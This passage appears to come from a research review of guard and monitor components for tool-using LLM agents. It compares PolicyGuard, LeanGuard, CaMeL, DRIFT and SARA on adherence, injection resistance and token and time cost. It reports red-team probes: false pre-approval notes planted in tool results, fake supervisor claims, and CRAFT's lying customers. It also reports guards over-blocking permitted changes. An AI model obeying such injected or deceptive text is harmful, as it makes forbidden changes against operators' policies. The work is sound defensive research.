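| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 29 (58%) | 24 | 5 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 36 (72%) | 23 | 13 | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 29 (58%) | 24 | 5 | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 39 (78%) | 24 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 24 (48%) | 18 | 6 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 22 (44%) | 19 | 3 | 51.0% |
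| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 30 (60%) | 24 | 6 | 69.5% |

The three agents together passed 15 more tasks with PolicyGuard, and 13 of those were refusals. PolicyGuard had little effect on how often agents completed permitted changes. ToolGuard also improved refusals, but Sonnet lost eight of its 13 action tasks with it. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, ToolGuard blocked 74% of proposed changes and PolicyGuard 44%.

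Whether ToolGuard helped GPT 5.4 depends on the measure. It raised pass^4 by six points but lowered the single-trial average by 6.5. ToolGuard's fixed code tends to give the same answer every time, so it made the agent more consistent, including in its failures. PolicyGuard's 12-point gain with Gemini is also a gain in consistency, since average success did not improve.

Resampling the 50 tasks gives a 95% interval of 2 to 24 points for PolicyGuard's gain with GPT 5.4, and 0 to 26 for Gemini. For Sonnet, Kang and colleagues ran four more trials per arm and found that average success rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. When they pooled the three agents, PolicyGuard did better in 20 of the 25 comparisons where the two arms' results differed (p = 0.003), but this test assumes that the three agents' results on the same task are independent.

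The refusal result holds under a stricter test that counts each task only once. All 13 discordant comparisons on refusal tasks favored PolicyGuard, and the six from GPT 5.4 must involve six different tasks. Even if the other agents improved only on those same six, the exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. On action tasks, the discordant comparisons split seven to five, which is no evidence of an effect.

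### Would any second look have helped?

The verifier was always the same model as the agent. If a stronger model had checked a weaker agent's calls, the gain could have come from the stronger model's ability rather than PolicyGuard's design. Using the same model for both mostly rules out this explanation, though not completely, because GPT 5.4 wrote the checklist that the Sonnet and Gemini verifiers used.

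Even with matching, any extra review might help. To test that, Kang and colleagues returned each proposed change to the GPT 5.4 agent and had it review its own call with the same policy and checklist. With this self-check, the agent completed 25 tasks in all four trials, compared with 23 for the plain agent and 29 with PolicyGuard. Taken at face value, a second look accounts for two of PolicyGuard's six extra tasks, and the verifier's independence accounts for the other four.

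The evidence for those four is weak. All four are refusals, and four discordant tasks in one direction give p = 0.125. The control also covers only one model. It makes independent review the more likely explanation but doesn't prove it.

### What the verifier needs to read

Two further ablations removed parts of the verifier's input. All arms below used GPT 5.4, and the figures are single-trial success rates. The unguarded agent's figures come from *POLICYGUIDE* (2026), a follow-up by Kang, Yu and Hwang.

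| What the verifier reads | Refusal tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Policy, without the dialogue | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Policy and dialogue | 95.8% | 26.0% |
| Checklist and dialogue | 100% | 28.8% |
| Policy, checklist and dialogue | 100% | 44.2% |

When the verifier was not given the dialogue, it still saw every earlier tool call and result, but the agent completed no action tasks in 104 runs. Refusals looked slightly better, because a guard that blocks every change also blocks the forbidden ones. On pass^4, this arm completed 23 refusal tasks and no action tasks, for a total of 46%. The unguarded agent also scored 46%, so the overall score can't be used to tell a working agent from one that can never change a booking.

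The zero follows almost directly from the verifier's instructions. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit yes before any change, and the verifier must treat a step as unmet if it finds no evidence that the step was done. Without the customer's messages, it can never find that yes. ToolGuard did not have access to the conversation either, but it allowed some changes because it did not check for consent.

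Adding the dialogue restored 26 points, but a verifier with the policy and the dialogue still left action tasks 17 points below the unguarded agent. Only the version that also had the checklist caught up.

Without the policy text, success on action tasks fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, and the share of blocked calls rose from 44% to 60%. But this arm also blocked a call whenever any checklist item was unmet, while the full version treats the checklist only as advice. This stricter rule could explain some or all of the drop. Separating the two effects would require an arm that removes the policy text but keeps the checklist as advice.

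Strictness did cause problems elsewhere. A manual audit found that five of the 48 checklist items required something the policy did not. In one Gemini run, the customer clearly agreed to the changes and the payment and told the agent to proceed, but the verifier blocked the call because the reply was not simply "yes".

### Hiding text from the component that decides

These results seem to contradict those on quarantined readers. AgentSys cut attack success by more than a factor of ten by keeping tool results away from the main agent, whereas in PolicyGuard no permitted change could be made when the verifier had no access to the conversation.

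However, AgentSys hid text that outsiders may have written, whereas the PolicyGuard ablation hid the customer's and agent's messages and left the tool results in view. The ablation shows that a judge of procedure needs the dialogue, but not that it needs to read everything a tool returns. A quarantine would still hurt if it hid facts that the policy depends on, such as a ticket's fare class.

PolicyGuard's verifier has a related weakness, because it is prompted to trust values confirmed by tool results over the customer's claims. That helps against a customer who lies, but indirect injections arrive through tool results. Kang and colleagues tested both channels on the 24 refusal tasks with GPT 5.4. The table shows how many tasks the agent refused correctly in all four trials.

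| Probe | No guard | PolicyGuard without the checklist | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| Customer claims that a supervisor approved the request | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Customer claims to have completed the checks earlier | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| Tool results contain a false note of pre-approval | 16 | 23 | 22 |

PolicyGuard kept its lead under every probe, although the lead fell from six tasks to three under the supervisor claim. The probes were fairly weak, since none made the unguarded agent fail more than two additional tasks. With the false note, calls that change the database went through in 11 of 96 unguarded runs and two of 96 guarded ones. The verifier's reasoning in those two guarded runs did not rely on the note. This result is encouraging for one fixed text, but it is little evidence of how PolicyGuard would handle an adaptive attack.

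A verifier could instead read the customer's messages and structured fields such as order status, but not free text from third parties. Testing this version on τ²-bench and AgentDojo would show whether one design can work for both kinds of adherence.

### LeanGuard: a refusal with and without a reason

PolicyGuard blocks a call and explains the problem in the same message, so its results can't show how much the explanation matters. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested blocking and explaining separately in *LEANGUARD*. They took the parts of the three τ²-bench policies that software can enforce and wrote them as 45 rules in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Before each call, their system gathers facts from the database and from a log of earlier events, and a program applies the rules to those facts. They proved that the program's decision always matches the rules' formal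 meaning.

The proof does not cover consent. In these tests, another model read the dialogue and turned replies such as "yes, go ahead" into the records that the rules require, and it sometimes made mistakes. LeanGuard therefore also depends on a model's reading of the conversation, though only for this one fact.

The experiment used five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model ran each task once per arm, which gives 1,390 runs per arm.

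| Arm | Tasks completed | Blocked calls | Denied actions later completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1,011 (72.7%) | – | – |
| Bare denial | 958 (68.9%) | 983 | 34 of 620 |
| Denial with the broken rule and a hint | 986 (70.9%) | 719 | 48 of 526 |

Blocking alone reduced the number of completed tasks by 53 (p = 0.007). Adding the reason for each denial recovered 28 of them, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.13). The remaining loss of 25 tasks is not statistically significant either (p = 0.21), but that does not show that there is no loss. Even denials without a reason did far less damage than AgentSentry's blocking arm, which ended the whole task at an alarm, while LeanGuard's agents could continue after a denial.

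Feedback most clearly affected what agents did after a blocked call. They repeated the call less often, and they were more likely to meet the missing requirement and then complete the action (p = 0.02). But runs with such a recovery account for only ten of the 28 extra completed tasks. The rest may come from shorter detours or luck.

Chance had a large effect on these results. For the 27B model, feedback appeared to reduce completed tasks from 211 to 198. The two arms had different outcomes on 73 tasks, but on 51 of those the monitor denied no calls in either arm, so the wording of denials could not have mattered. The other 22 split 13 to 9. Sankar and colleagues reasonably conclude that feedback did not clearly hurt this model. The same noise must also affect the four models for which feedback seemed to help, but they don't give this breakdown for those models. *Formal Policy Enforcement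 for Agentic Systems* (2026), a study of another rule-based monitor, shows the noise directly by separating out pairs of runs in which the checks ran but blocked nothing.

Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. LeanGuard allowed none, which its design guarantees because it enforces the same rules that define a violation. The 33 is an undercount because the researchers found these calls by replaying the unguarded runs through the rules, and a replay cannot check consent. When the guard was on, missing confirmation was one of the most common reasons it denied a call.

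The whole net loss came from retail, where success fell by 7.9 points with feedback. Success rose by about 2.5 points in airline and telecom. One retail rule was stricter than the shop's own policy, and calls broke it 158 times. Part of the loss may therefore come from an error in translating the policy, which no proof about the checking program would reveal.

### Showing, telling and enforcing

Neither PolicyGuard nor LeanGuard has an arm that advises the agent without blocking it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, included one. Their simulated user gives the agent a project of, for example, 15 purchasing steps, then asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. The agent should carry out each permitted step exactly once, unless the user orders a repeat. With Qwen3-235B and no reasoning before each turn,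 the share of projects without any error was:

| What the agent gets | Projects without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist of what is done, blocked or cancelled | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, and a gate that refuses wrong steps | 98% |

Telling the agent what to do raised the score more than enforcing it with a gate did. But the instructions may not account for the whole rise from 55% to 84%, because the instruction arm also had a model call that worked out which step the user meant. The 98% mostly reflects the gate, since a program that attempted every requested step would score 99% with the same gate. When the model reasoned before each turn, the two arms with instructions no longer differed significantly.

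The same kind of gate, built from τ²-bench's airline policy, raised the 235B agent's single-trial success from 39% to 54%. It did not help a 35B agent that seldom broke the policy. On another benchmark, PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from free text when an action is due. Enforcing the gate's decisions there made the 35B agent perform worse than it did with the conversation alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when violations are frequent and can be identified from recorded facts.

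### Procedures with nothing to block

A guard on database changes cannot catch an agent skipping a step that doesn't change the database. Telecom support has many steps like this, such as checking for a signal before telling the customer to reset the phone. PolicyGuard raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 22 to 23 of 114 tasks in telecom, and by one task in retail.

PolicyGuide, the follow-up system, turns the policy into a flowchart. Its verifier runs after every customer message, tracks the agent's place in the flowchart and suggests the next step. It can also interrupt a premature change, but the agent can make the change anyway by repeating the call. The ablation is nearly a full factorial of the flowchart and the external verifier. These are pass^4 scores for GPT 5.4.

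| Arm | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (40 tasks) | Telecom (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Flowchart in the agent's prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| External verifier with the plain policy | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| External verifier with the flowchart | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

In telecom, the flowchart alone added 7.5 points and the verifier alone added 10, but together they added 42.5. This is 25 points more than the sum of their separate gains, so the contribution of each depends on the other. In retail, the flowchart lowered the score by 22.5 points when it was in the agent's prompt and raised it by 15 when it was in the verifier's. Researchers who tested it only in the agent's prompt would have rejected a useful component.

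Kang and colleagues also checked whether successful telecom runs had followed the required order of steps. PolicyGuard raised the number of runs with a correct outcome from 79 to 88 out of 160, but the number that also followed the procedure fell from 28 to 21. With PolicyGuide, 142 runs had a correct outcome, and 90 of those also followed the procedure. A correct final database is therefore poor evidence that the agent followed the procedure.

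Whether PolicyGuard reduces or increases skipped steps depends on how they are defined. In the June paper, the share of GPT 5.4's airline changes that lacked a required lookup fell from 33.8% to 29.1% with PolicyGuard. In the August paper, which counted only successful runs and derived the required lookups from ToolGuard's checks, the share rose from 25.4% to 32.5%.

### Customers who keep pushing

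The customers in these tests mostly accept a refusal. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, a more determined customer made up of four models. One finds the parts of the policy that block the customer's request, another invents a story, and a third lists facts to withhold, such as that the ticket is basic economy. The fourth talks to the agent. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action.

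On 20 airline requests, with four attempts at each, CRAFT, which uses lies fitted to the policy, succeeded against GPT-4o in 70.0% of attempts. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 50.0%, an ordinary simulated customer in 42.5%, and a stock jailbreak prompt in 35.0%. Nakash and colleagues found that simple defences helped, but much of the problem remained. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

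There are very few tests of guards against such customers. Kang and colleagues ran CRAFT's 20 airline requests against GPT 5.4, again with four attempts each. The reported rates correspond to 16 successes in 80 attempts without a guard, ten with PolicyGuard and seven with PolicyGuide. The six fewer successes with PolicyGuard could come from just two of the 20 requests. The test also compared whole systems, so it doesn't show which part of either guard resisted the customer.

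PolicyGuard's supervisor probe, in which the simulated customer insists if the agent resists, comes closest to a component ablation under pressure. PolicyGuard refused correctly on 21 of 24 tasks both with and without the checklist. None of these studies removes the dialogue, the flowchart or the explanation of a refusal while a customer keeps insisting.

The explanation is the most interesting to test, because hearing which requirement is missing helps an honest customer but also shows a dishonest one what to invent next. A suitable experiment would try denials with and without explanations on each of three customers: one who accepts a refusal, one who repeats the request, and one who adapts the story to each reason given.

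## What each component costs in tokens and time

An operator choosing between these components also needs to know how many tokens and how much time each one adds. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and extra model calls can make the user wait. The operator can't tell from a whole system's totals which component to drop, so experimenters need to measure tokens and time in the same arms as adherence.

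### Charging costs to components

The basic method is to log every model call with the component that made it. Bhowmik (2026) did this in *The Price of Safety* for defences that protect an agent's long-term memory from planted text. A local program relayed all the model calls and tagged each one as the agent's, the defence's or the grader's. With no attacks, screening each message added 1.5% to the agent's tokens, and filtering each retrieved memory added 3.0%. Using both, plus two defences that call no model, added 4.5%.

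These percentages count only the tokens that the defences used themselves. When a check refuses a tool call, the agent usually tries something else, and those extra turns appear under the agent's own tag. A fuller account of the extra tokens per task is

extra tokens = D/N + P + c × v + r × t.

D is work done once per deployment, such as writing PolicyGuard's checklist, and is spread over N tasks. P is planning done once per task. The check runs c times and uses v tokens each time. The agent takes r more turns than it would without the component, and each extra turn uses t tokens.

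The last term can be large because the agent resends the whole conversation at every turn. Guerin and Guerin (2026) explain in *KAIJU* that turn i sends the base context plus i tool results. With 5,000 tokens of base context and 1,000 per result, seven turns send 63,000 tokens in total. An eighth turn, after a late refusal, adds another 13,000.

A quarantined model can save tokens when the agent would otherwise resend a long text every turn. Suppose a 2,000-token email arrives early in a task and six turns follow. A monolithic agent sends the email with each turn, which uses 12,000 tokens. If a quarantined model reads it once and returns a 100-token summary, the total is about 2,700 tokens (2,000 to read the email, 100 to write the summary and 600 to send the summary six times), plus the quarantined model's own instructions.

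### Cost per attempt and per completed task

A component that ends tasks early makes r negative. SPA's flow check, for example, stopped about 53% of runs with real tools before any tool ran. Stopped runs use few tokens, so an agent that often fails can look efficient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undefended agent uses 10,000 tokens on each of 100 tasks and completes 80. With a guard, it gives up on 50 tasks after 2,000 tokens each, uses 12,000 on each of the other 50, and completes 40 of those.

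| Invented example | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Guard | 7,000 | 17,500 |

The guard lowers the cost per attempt by 30% but raises the cost per completed task by 40%. An operator needs the cost per attempt to predict the bill and the cost per completed task to judge whether the guard is worth using.

### DRIFT's token table

Li and colleagues counted the tokens that eight versions of a GPT-4o-mini agent used on AgentDojo without attacks. Progent, one of the systems they compared with DRIFT, checks the arguments of each call against a policy that a model can update during the task.

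| System | Tokens, in millions | Multiple of undefended | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 0.82 | 1.0 | 21.4 |
| Tool filter | 0.49 | 0.6 | 86.6 |
| Spotlighting | 0.88 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| DRIFT | 2.37 | 2.9 | 20.9 |
| Injection detector | 2.58 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Progent | 2.60 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| Request repeated | 5.43 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| CaMeL | 6.09 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

The tool filter saves tokens because an agent normally receives the descriptions of all its tools, often dozens, at every call. Removing most of those descriptions saves more tokens than the filtering call uses.

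DRIFT uses 2.9 times as many tokens per attempt as the undefended agent. It also completed fewer benign tasks, 56 compared with 66, so it uses 3.4 times as many tokens per completed task, about 42,300 compared with 12,400.

The efficiency score is utility minus attack success rate, divided by tokens. It mixes two sets of runs, because the token counts come from attack-free runs but the utility is measured under attack. For DRIFT, the score uses the 50.9% utility under attack rather than the 57.3% benign utility. Even setting aside this mismatch, DRIFT scores slightly below having no defence and far below the tool filter, although Li and colleagues describe the gap to the filter as slight.

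The entry of 5.43 million tokens for the repeated request is probably wrong. In a later paper that shares two authors with DRIFT, Shi and colleagues report 5.43 million with attacks and 2.98 million without them.

All of these figures are for whole systems. DRIFT's additional 1.55 million tokens, about 16,000 per task, cover its planner, validator and isolator together. Token counts for the five arms of its ablation would help separate the three components' shares, and the researchers could report those counts without new runs if they kept the logs.

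### Why tokens and waiting time differ

Shi and colleagues measured tokens and time for their defence, Tool-Guard, which protects against instructions hidden in tool descriptions. Two model checks examine each proposed call. If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list. It then queries the planning model once with each list, so a poisoned description in one list cannot influence the use of a tool in the other.

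The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo without attacks. The times are averages that give the four settings equal weight.

| System | Tokens, in millions | Multiple | Seconds per task | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 0.84 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Tool-Guard | 1.22 | 1.5 | 25.2 | 3.7 |
| Progent | 3.07 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| DRIFT | 3.45 | 4.1 | 52.1 | 7.6 |

Progent uses two and a half times as many tokens as Tool-Guard but takes less than a third of the time. Tool-Guard makes several model calls per step, but it keeps the token count down by including each tool's description in only one of the two planning queries. Shi and colleagues don't explain why Progent is faster. It may be because models process long inputs quickly but generate output one token at a time, so a call with a long input and a short answer can use many tokens without taking long.

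DRIFT used 3.45 million tokens here and 2.37 million in its own paper, with the same model and benchmark, and its ranking relative to Progent reversed. A small difference between two systems in such a table is therefore weak evidence about which uses fewer tokens. A system's token use as a multiple of the undefended agent's also depends on whether there is an attack. When Shi and colleagues poisoned the tool descriptions, the undefended agent's total nearly doubled, to 1.61 million, and DRIFT's multiple fell from 4.1 to 3.0.

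Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of tokens. Tool-Guard's two planning queries, for example, could run at the same time because neither depends on the other. With prompt caching, the provider keeps a processed copy of the opening text that successive calls share, so it can charge less for that text and answer sooner. The number of tokens stays the same. A component that changes the opening text, for instance by changing the list of tools, can lose these benefits.

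Experimenters should log new input, cached input and output tokens separately. They should also record the total duration of all calls and the time from the user's request to the final answer.

### SARA's split between agent and guard

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) divides the overhead of a defence, SARA, between the guard and the agent. The agent reads tool results as usual. A model-based guard lists the effects that the user's request permits and checks each tool result for text that prompts an action. After it finds such text, it reviews any later tool call that has real effects.

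The table gives averages per attacked AgentDojo task with GPT-4o-mini. The last column is total input divided by utility under attack. MELON, included for comparison, reruns each step with the user's request masked and compares the resulting tool calls.

| System | Agent input tokens | Guard input tokens | Agent calls | Guard calls | Input per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 13,540 | – | 4.25 | – | 24,200 |
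| MELON | 9,620 | 8,470 | 3.41 | 5.13 | 37,200 |
| SARA | 17,010 | 8,850 | 4.87 | 2.42 | 40,800 |

SARA's guard used 8,850 tokens per task, and the agent used 3,470 more than it did without SARA. Together these raised total token use by 91%. Counting only the guard's tokens, as Bhowmik's method does, would put the overhead at 65%. On AgentDyn, where tasks require more replanning, the figures are 121% for the total and 90% for the guard alone.

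The paper attributes the agent's extra work to replanning after refusals. Some of it may come from finishing more tasks, since utility under attack rose from 56.0% to 63.4%.

The figure for the guard's share of tokens may be too low. As described, SARA needs one call to interpret the request and one for each tool result, which should come to more than 2.42 calls in tasks where the agent makes nearly five. The guard may have reused stored answers across attacked versions of the same task, in which case it would use more tokens on new requests.

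An agent that fails early can seem more efficient than it is, as with MELON. Its agent used 29% fewer input tokens than the undefended agent and made fewer calls, but it completed only 48.6% of user tasks. SARA used 43% more input tokens than MELON per attempt, but only 10% more per completed task.

CaMeL's token overhead relative to an undefended agent is also much lower in this comparison than in DRIFT's table. It used 2.1 times the input tokens here, compared with 7.4 times the tokens in that table. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. The presence of attacks may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

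### Checks by code and checks by a model

Ordinary code can check a call faster than a model can. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the two on shell commands that coding agents proposed. ShellPlan, the code check, translates each command into a fixed plan and compares it with a list of permitted uses. Its median time was 1.28 milliseconds per task, while a model judge on a remote server took 6,062 milliseconds, about 4,700 times as long.

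| Arm | Gate time per task (median) | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Blocked calls in harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 ms | 93 | 0 |
| ShellPlan | 1.28 ms | 74 | 101 |
| Model judge | 6,062 ms | 87 | 19 |

The gate time misses nearly all of the delay that a refusal can cause. ShellPlan blocked harmless calls 101 times, and each block can lead to another model call, which may take seconds. The loss of 19 tasks probably overstates the effect on ordinary work, because 40 of the 100 runs deliberately called for shell syntax that ShellPlan does not support. Fifteen of the 19 lost tasks came from the four smaller or mid-tier models and four from the six strongest, which were better at rewriting a refused command.

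Extra turns can even make a code check more expensive than a model. Kang and colleagues recorded what they spent on 200 airline conversations per arm. ToolGuard's checks call no model, unlike PolicyGuard's verifier. Dividing their totals by the number of runs, and by the number of successful runs, gives these costs in US cents:

| Agent | Guard | Cost per run | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
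| GPT 5.4 | None | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23.5 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 29.4 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 25.1 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 10.7 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 9.9 | 14.3 |

With Sonnet and Gemini, ToolGuard cost more per run than PolicyGuard, probably because of retries. On tasks that required changing a booking, ToolGuard added 3.9 turns to Sonnet's conversations, while PolicyGuard added 1.7. With GPT 5.4, ToolGuard was cheaper per run but still more expensive per successful run.

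PolicyGuard had a larger effect on time than on price. With GPT 5.4, it raised the price of a run by 21% and the average duration by 40%, from 32.4 to 45.3 seconds. With Gemini, it raised the price by 7% and the duration by 66%. The median check took 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4, and there were about 1.3 checks per task, so the checks account for roughly 10 of the 13 extra seconds. The longer conversations probably account for most of the rest.

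A smaller verifier, GPT 5.4-mini, cut the median check to 2.6 seconds and brought the average task back to 32.8 seconds, but the share of tasks completed in all four trials fell from 58% to 52%, erasing half of the gain over the unguarded agent. Kang and colleagues measured these times without prompt caching, which might speed up a verifier that rereads a growing conversation.

### Planning before acting

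Planning in advance delays the first tool call but lets independent calls run in parallel. KAIJU, an agent system, first plans a graph of tool calls, then runs each call as soon as the results it needs are ready. A model reviews the results and can add steps, so the system's times show the effect of planning and parallel execution, not of forbidding changes to the plan.

Guerin and Guerin compared three review schedules with an agent that chose its calls turn by turn and could request several in one turn. They used 40 queries, ten of each type. The table gives average seconds per query.

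| Query type | Turn by turn | Plan, review after a set number of calls | Plan, review after each wave of calls | Plan, review of every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Targeted | 11.3 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 17.8 |
| Complex | 28.9 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 33.5 |
| Computational | 43.7 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Planning added between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds on simple queries. On complex ones, the fastest planning version took a third of the baseline's time, but the version that reviewed every result was slower than the baseline throughout. How often the agent reviewed results therefore mattered as much as whether it planned.

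The comparison favours planning because the planning versions used GPT-4.1 to plan and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to review, while the baseline used GPT-4.1 for everything. Such a difference can mislead. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the memory filter, but a change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. Running KAIJU with GPT-4.1 throughout would remove this problem.

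The baseline was also sometimes faster because it did less work. In one test, a user asked for the current distance from the Moon to the Sun. The baseline's only search failed, so it answered from memory after 3.6 seconds. KAIJU ran two searches and took 6.1 seconds. An average over all attempts would count the baseline's answer from memory as time saved.

### Costs by type of component

The table below lists the separate figures for each type of component. Multiples are relative to the undefended agent, and a dash means the studies above give no separate figure. The last column covers runs without attacks, and its figures come from different models and benchmarks.

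| Component | Extra model calls | Tokens | Delay | Lost utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | None | About 1.0× | – | – |
| Marks around tool results | None | 1.1× | – | No clear loss |
| Quarantined model | At least one per text read | – | – | 7.4 points (AgentSys, isolation only) |
| Plan made in advance | At least one per task | – | 0.3–1.5 s on simple queries (KAIJU) | 20.3 points (DRIFT's strict plan) |
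| Provenance labels with a flow check | None for the check itself | – | – | 24 points (SPA); 9 of 97 tasks (FIDES) |
| Tool filter | One per task | 0.6× | – | 5.8 points on AgentDojo, 20.8 on AgentDyn (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Call check by code | None, apart from retries | – | 1.28 ms per task, apart from retries (ShellPlan) | 19 of 100 tasks (ShellPlan) |
| Call check by a model | 1.3 per task (PolicyGuard); 2.4 (SARA) | 1.9× (SARA) | 13–45 s per task (PolicyGuard) | No clear loss (PolicyGuard); 5.8 points (SARA) |

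## Why studies disagree about the same component

Most of the results so far come from one study each. CaMeL, which combines a program written in advance with a quarantined model and flow policies, is an exception because several teams have rerun it while testing their own systems. Li and colleagues included it in their tests of DRIFT, and *PACE* covers it too. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues) and *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues) added two more reruns in October 2026.

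### CaMeL on AgentDojo

The last column is probably utility under attack in every row, although *PACE* does not specify.

| Rerun | Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Utility, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 40.7% |
| Hempel and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 37.0% |
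| Hempel and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% |
| *PACE* | Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| *PACE* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 60.0% |
| *PACE* | gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 36.1% | 57.0% |

Six of the eight rates are 0.4% or lower, and both exceptions come from *PACE*.

The choice of attack doesn't explain the exceptions. *PACE* reports the worst of three attack texts, but CaMeL's rates were still 24.5% and 36.1% with just the one that Li and colleagues apparently used. Averaging doesn't explain them either, because rates of zero in every setting average to zero under any weighting.

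The model could matter, because although an attacker can't add a call to CaMeL's program, a model might write programs that already contain calls the attacker can use. This would have to happen very often to explain the results with gpt-5.6-luna. In that test, 227 of 629 attacks succeeded, but the developers' own audit found that the user's permission covers the attacker's calls in only 254 of the 629 task-attack pairs.

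The other arms give more reason to suspect the test itself. Without a defence, gpt-5.6-luna carried out all 629 attacks with one of the texts, although it obeyed only 8% to 20% of the injections in AgentDyn's three domains. The injection detector cut attack success by a factor of two to ten in the tests by Li, Shavit, Hempel, Du and their colleagues, but in *PACE* it raised Qwen's rate under one attack from 48.0% to 99.5%. Five of CaMeL's PASB figures are also identical to another defence's figures on a different benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

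The two high rates therefore probably reflect a fault in the attack setup or the scoring more than a weakness in CaMeL. Someone could settle this by checking the logs of each successful attack to see whether the program contained the attacker's call before the agent read any untrusted text.

### One name, several implementations

When a defence is rerun on another benchmark, the implementation tested is often different, even though the name is the same. Du and colleagues ran the original CaMeL code on AgentDojo. On ASB, they switched off the parts that need manual configuration. Attack success there was 19.0%, compared with 46.8% without a defence. On DTap, a 2026 benchmark with 14 domains and attacks written by a red-teaming agent, they used another team's version, which only approximates how CaMeL tracks data. Attack success there was 28.4%, compared with 38.7% without a defence. The DTap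 runs also used GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4.1, so the model, tasks, attacks and implementation all changed.

FIDES had a similar problem in *PACE*'s test on WASP, the web-browsing benchmark. The published rates are consistent with 42 attacks of each type. The table covers the attacks that put the injected text in a web address.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, FIDES | User tasks completed, no defence | User tasks completed, FIDES |
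|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 6 | 17 | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 13 | 79.8% | 32.1% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 2 | 10 | 86.9% | 59.5% |

FIDES appears to have made the agent easier to attack. For Qwen, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.035 even if no attack succeeded in both arms. But a flow check only blocks calls, so it should not make more attacks succeed. The developers had to adapt FIDES to the web environment, which probably meant writing new labels and rules for browser tools. The agent completed no user tasks and still obeyed 17 of 42 attackers, which is better evidence of a bad adaptation than of a flaw in flow control. Running the adapted version with its checks off would show whether the checks or the rest of the adaptation caused the increase.

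### Why numbers from two papers cannot be subtracted

The two October replications overlap enough to compare arm by arm. Both used GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, AgentDojo and the same named attack text. Both also seem to weight the four settings equally, since no whole number of completed tasks out of 97 gives a benign utility of 82.7%.

| Arm | Attack success, Hempel and colleagues | Attack success, Du and colleagues | Benign utility, Hempel and colleagues | Benign utility, Du and colleagues |
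|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 62.5% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| Request repeated | 44.6% | 48.1% | 87.6% | 86.1% |
| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 9.0% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 0.2% | 38.0% | 42.5% |

The undefended agents differ by 15.5 points. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark version, because Hempel and colleagues report 629 attacked runs, while Du and colleagues' intervals are consistent with a larger set. But the added runs are all in Workspace, and Du and colleagues' average would still be 53.3% even if every Workspace attack had failed. The rest of the gap probably comes from the surrounding program or the system prompt, because Hempel and colleagues used their own test program and a short, neutral prompt.

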